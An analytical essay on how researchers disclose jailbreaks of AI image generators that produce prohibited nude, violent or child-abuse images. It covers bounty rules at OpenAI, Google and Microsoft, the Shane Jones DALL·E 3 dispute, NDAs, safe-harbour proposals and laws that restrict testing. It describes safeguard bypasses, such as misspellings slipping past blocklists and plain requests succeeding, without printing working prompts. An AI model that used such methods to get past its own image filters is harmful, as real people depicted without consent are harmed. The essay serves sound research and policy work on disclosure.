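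The second programme, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, opened on 25 March and covers risks of abuse that don't count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). Jailbreaks are out of scope here too, as are general ways past the content policy "without demonstrable safety or abuse impact". OpenAI may still pay, case by case, for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix.

A reliable method of making fake nudes of real people should meet the first condition, although the victim is usually not a user. The second is harder to meet because, by OpenAI's own reasoning, a whole family of successful prompts has no discrete remedy. A more serious weakness could therefore be less likely to qualify. This is my reading of the rules, and OpenAI may apply them more generously.

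Google set up a bounty programme for its AI products in October 2025. SecurityWeek reports that the programme excludes jailbreaks, though Google still wants to hear about them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* adds that Google directs people to the reporting functions inside its products.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who want a clearinghouse for jailbreak reports, tried those functions. One is a thumbs-down button with a label for unsafe content. It sends no acknowledgement and offers no way to track the report. The other is a form for reporting illegal content, with a notice that submitting it does not guarantee any action. Neither has room to describe the jailbreak method. A developer who receives one bad image this way learns that its filter failed once, but not that someone can make it fail at will.

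Microsoft's rules offer the clearest route for reporting harmful content. The AI bounty that Microsoft (2023) announced covered Bing Image Creator. Its successor, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, last revised on 20 October 2026, pays up to $30,000 for security flaws and normally nothing for harmful content. But researchers can still report such content through Microsoft's security portal by marking it "AI derived harm".

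Microsoft also publishes the categories it uses to sort these reports, including sexual content (which covers graphic material and sexual violence), hate, self-harm and incitement to violence. Staff decide only whether an issue is in scope for investigation and don't rate its severity, so a researcher won't learn how urgent Microsoft considers the problem.

| Company | Payment for a prohibited picture | Where to report it |
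|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Normally none, with case-by-case exceptions | A form for model behaviour |
| Google | None | Feedback functions in the product |
| Microsoft | Normally none | The security portal, under "AI derived harm" |

The lack of payment matters less to a university researcher, who wants a publication, than to someone who tests systems for a living. Both need someone at the company to read the report and try to reproduce the attack.

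The promises of legal protection come with conditions. OpenAI extends its safe harbour to research on model content, although it doesn't pay for that research. But researchers must follow its policy, which requires them to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorises its release. OpenAI aims to do so within 90 days. If the rule also applies to content reports, publishing after an embargo as short as Mindgard's 22 days would be safe only with OpenAI's agreement.

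The policy also denies protection to anyone who uses threats or "other tactics to elicit a response under duress". This clause is plainly aimed at extortion, but the policy doesn't explicitly exempt publication deadlines, which coordinated disclosure depends on. A researcher who writes "I will publish in 90 days" is not extorting anyone, but some researchers might still worry about losing protection.

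### The engineer who reported DALL·E 3

In its bounty rules, Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. This makes sense because OpenAI trained the models, but it leaves unclear who should act when a Microsoft product uses an OpenAI model. Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, ran into this problem in December 2023.

Jones gave his account in a letter of 30 January 2024 to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington State. He wrote that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL·E 3, which Microsoft used in its own image generator. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. On 14 December 2023 he published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. According to Jones, Microsoft's legal department then demanded that he delete the post, which he did, and never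 gave him the reasons it had promised.

OpenAI said it had investigated the report as soon as it arrived on 1 December and had confirmed that the technique did not bypass its safety systems. Microsoft said its own teams had reached the same conclusion about its image products. It added that a senior manager had passed Jones's concerns to OpenAI, and that it had recommended that he use internal channels so it could test his claims before he made them public.

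Both accounts could be true, because a technique can get a prohibited picture out of the model and still fail to get it past a later check on the finished image. In that case, Jones would have beaten a safeguard, but the companies could still correctly say that he had not beaten the system. Alternatively, one side may have been mistaken. Jones did not publish the technique, so outsiders could not test it, and no independent body was responsible for testing it.

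On 6 March 2024 Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, and to Microsoft's board. This time he complained about the violent and sexual pictures that Microsoft's image generator produced, and said he had been asking the company for months to withdraw it until it had better safeguards. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that Microsoft then blocked certain words and phrases, including some misspellings, and warned users that it might suspend them.

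Blocking a list of words and their misspellings is a narrow repair, and three months of private reports had apparently not produced even that. The timing suggests that the letter to the regulator prompted the changes, although Microsoft may already have been working on them. Jones also had advantages that most researchers lack, because he worked for Microsoft, knew whom to ask and could get a senior manager to forward his report. However, an outside researcher would not have had an employer who could tell her to take a letter down.

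### Secrecy agreements and in-house grading

More than two years later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a system with much the same faults. They write mostly about language models that could help someone build a weapon, but several of their complaints also apply to image generators.

Researchers who report a problem may get no substantive reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a method of attack that worked on its model across many harmful subjects, with screenshots as evidence. He used the address that the company's bounty rules give for such problems but got only an automated reply. Mindgard got the same response when it reported a problem with Grok in June 2026. Gleave, as head of FAR.AI, does get answers, but he finds that the companies dispute how serious a problem is and set their own timetable for fixing it.

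Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain why some developers don't respond to reports. They cite legal scholars who warned that a developer's record of its model's risks "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". A company that acknowledges a report can no longer claim it didn't know about the weakness. This motive is plausible but unproven, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Ignoring a report is also legally risky, because the researcher keeps a copy.

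The bounties that do pay for jailbreaks usually concern biological or chemical weapons, and participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). For its biology bounty, OpenAI (2025) stated that "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" fell under the NDA. Anthropic's programme bars participants from discussing weaknesses without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that it isn't clear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same flaw.

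An embargo protects the public while a filter is open to attack, but if an NDA is indefinite, it continues to protect the company's reputation after the filter is repaired. Letting a company suppress the bare fact that a repaired weakness existed seems much harder to justify than strict secrecy about weapons, which is defensible because a leak could be catastrophic and no patch could undo it.

The main public bounties don't normally cover nudity or gore, so researchers who test for them are usually freer to publish than participants in a biology bounty. However, they have a weaker claim on the developer's attention. If companies extended their bounties to such images on the same terms, researchers might gain a proper channel for reporting their findings but lose the right to disclose them publicly.

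Companies also assess the reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish. They like to say that their models have withstood outside testing, so they have a reason to play down successful attacks. In the Jones case, two companies said a technique didn't work, and nobody else could check.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers for four changes:

- NDAs should leave researchers free to publish in part, and to warn governments and other affected companies.
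- Developers should publish their criteria for a serious jailbreak. An independent expert should ideally hear appeals, and a company that overrules the expert should have to count that decision in published statistics.
- Reporting channels should stay open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two for one product.
- Companies should regularly share jailbreak data and what they know about repairs. Several already have an agreement to do so through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

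They would later hand much of this to the clearinghouse, which would also check who is submitting each report and pay bounties with money from the developers. That funding could compromise the clearinghouse's independence, although a body funded by many companies has less reason to please any one of them than that company's own staff do.

One programme already comes close to what Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Anthropic recently opened a channel for reporting ways to get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report without signing an NDA, publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the American government had reportedly made Anthropic suspend access to the model over its cyber abilities days after launch.

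A developer of image generators could copy these rules without solving any technical problem first. It would need more staff to handle reports, because many people can make an image generator misbehave and most of their reports would concern minor failures. Clear criteria would help. The company could ask for a stated number of attempts and successes, and give priority to methods that work on photographs of real people.

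### A promise not to punish researchers

Even a good reporting channel doesn't protect the testing that comes before a report. Terms of service generally forbid users from seeking prohibited content, which researchers must do to test a filter. In automated monitoring, a large study such as White Circle's looks like persistent abuse.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers make two promises to researchers. The legal promise is not to sue over good-faith research that follows accepted rules of disclosure, and the technical promise is not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing it. Most safe harbours in computer security include only the legal promise, but the technical one may matter more for research on a hosted image generator. A company can end a project in seconds by banning the researcher's account, whereas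 a lawsuit is expensive for the company and likely to bring it bad press.

The obvious objection is that abusers will claim to be researchers. If the company closes a man's account for making nude pictures of a colleague, he could say he was testing the filter, and his requests alone might not prove otherwise. If the company had to believe him, the promise would make it harder to close abusers' accounts, which is one of the few safeguards that work against people who keep trying.

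A safe harbour need not depend on what people say about themselves. Longpre and colleagues suggest that developers let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or else offer a transparent appeal after a suspension. Conduct also distinguishes researchers from people misusing the generator fairly well. A researcher can register an account and a plan beforehand, avoid photographs of people who haven't consented, keep the pictures secure and submit a report. The man in the example has done none of this, so a rule that required it would not protect him.

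Microsoft already uses a simple form of registration, asking people who test Copilot to include a particular string of letters in their account names. Anyone can add those letters, so they don't prove good faith, but the company can use them to identify accounts to review before banning them. A company worried about misuse could also limit how many prohibited pictures a registered account may produce and review its logs. A dishonest researcher might still misuse such an account, but would have less freedom than with an open-weight model.

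Registration can also disadvantage honest people. If the developer chooses who may test, it can choose friendly testers, and a student or independent researcher may find nobody to vouch for her. Letting people appeal after a suspension is fairer to them, but it leaves them without an account while they wait. Offering both routes would be better than either alone. According to Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes a small exception that lets journalists, academics and security researchers report vulnerabilities through the feedback buttons. That post predates the October 2025 programme, and the exception does not promise to leave their accounts alone.

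A company can waive only its own rights, and the main US federal law against computer hacking also allows criminal charges. In 2022 the Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to bring such charges over good-faith security research. This guidance doesn't stop private lawsuits, and its definition of such research refers to security flaws. It is unclear whether a nude picture that gets past a filter reveals a "security flaw", and companies' bounty rules are unhelpful on the same question.

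American copyright law can also prohibit breaking technical locks on software. In 2024 the Copyright Office rejected a proposed exemption for research into the trustworthiness of generative AI. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms rather than from the copyright rule. If so, a safe harbour from the companies would remove the larger obstacle.

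### The safeguard that outsiders cannot test directly

None of these promises helps a researcher whose method produces sexual images of children. Microsoft's list of content categories includes such images, but the company's security response centre says it "is unable to accept reports of this nature" and sends people to other reporting tools. The researcher can't attach the images as evidence, and in most places she committed a crime by creating them.

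In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 makes it an offence to make an indecent photograph of a child, or a realistic imitation of one. People who need to make such an image to prevent or investigate crime have a defence, but there is no general defence for testing a product. The Act's "legitimate reason" defence covers possessing or showing images in some circumstances, but not making them.

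A researcher who tests an image generator's safety filter in good faith may break the law by finding a flaw. If she sends a request that she expects the filter to refuse and the filter fails, she may have made an illegal image. She can't know beforehand whether it will fail, and the risk is greatest with the worst filters. A sensible researcher therefore avoids such tests altogether, which leaves outsiders with little evidence about the safeguard that matters most.

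In November 2025 the British government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill to deal with this. As announced, it would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the IWF, to test whether models can produce this material. The government also said it would bring together experts to work out how to keep the images secure and look after the people who have to see them.

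Authorisation of this kind removes the threat of prosecution for only a few organisations, so a university group or a security company would still need its own designation. The power to authorise tests also doesn't oblige developers to have their models tested, a gap the IWF has complained about. But it would allow someone other than the developer to find out before release whether the safeguard works.

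United States federal law is also strict. Its definition of child pornography covers computer-made pictures that are indistinguishable from a real child in a sexual act, and pictures altered to show an identifiable child in one. A person charged with possession has a narrow defence if they had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police. This might protect someone who came across an image by accident, but a systematic test, which deliberately sends many requests, would fall well outside it. Entirely imaginary pictures raise constitutional questions about free speech, but a careful researcher would not risk prosecution to settle them.

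Only the legislature can give testers a dependable exemption, because neither the developer's consent nor a prosecutor's good will changes the statute. The exemption would need tight limits, because offenders could use it if anybody could claim it after an arrest. The British approach avoids this by naming the authorised organisations in advance. Someone found with illegal images has a defence only if they belong to one of those organisations and were following its procedures.

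The three positions in the dispute nearly agree about publication only in this area. Nobody can lawfully publish the pictures, and a list of working prompts would invite readers to commit a crime. An authorised tester could still report everything to the developer and publish a pass rate.

### The EU ban and what a published weakness might prove

So far, the law has mostly restricted researchers who test these systems. From 2 December 2026, an EU ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material also puts pressure on providers, the companies that offer such systems. A provider that has broken the law will not welcome a paper showing how easily its image generator makes such material, and the paper might interest a regulator.

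A paper describing a filter attack may be strong or weak evidence, depending on the kind of breach a regulator alleges. No court can have applied the ban yet, so what follows is inference. If the regulator alleges that a company built its product to undress people, the evidence will come from the product's design and advertising. For a nudify website, that evidence is enough, and a paper describing a filter attack adds nothing.

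The makers of a general image generator with a filter, by contrast, can say that they never intended the prohibited use, so the question would be whether they had taken adequate precautions. Hardly any safeguard is perfect, and a law that treated every failure as a breach would forbid nearly every image generator. A method that needs expert knowledge and hundreds of attempts would be weak evidence of negligence, while a plain request that works most of the time, as many did on Grok, would be strong evidence.

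The company's knowledge of the flaw would probably matter too. Suppose a researcher sends a full report in January, receives an automated reply, and finds in June that the same prompts still work. Her dated report and second test show that the company had been told about the flaw and had time to fix it. That is far more damaging to the company than a paper that takes it by surprise. Providers would also have a good reason to respond to reports, since fixing a flaw quickly would be their best evidence of having taken care.

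The same reasoning could instead lead a badly run company to have no reporting address at all, so that it can say nobody told it about its weaknesses. A regulator could discourage this by treating the lack of a channel as a failing in itself. Otherwise, companies that invite reports are at a disadvantage to competitors that don't, because they build up a record of their own weaknesses.

Evidence of this kind depends more on a careful method than on full disclosure. A regulator would want to know how many attempts the researcher made, who judged the pictures, which version she tested and when. She could give the regulator the prompts in confidence and publish only the finding. The release date would matter especially for an open-weight model, because a regulator could ask why the provider released the next version with a weakness that researchers had described in the last one.
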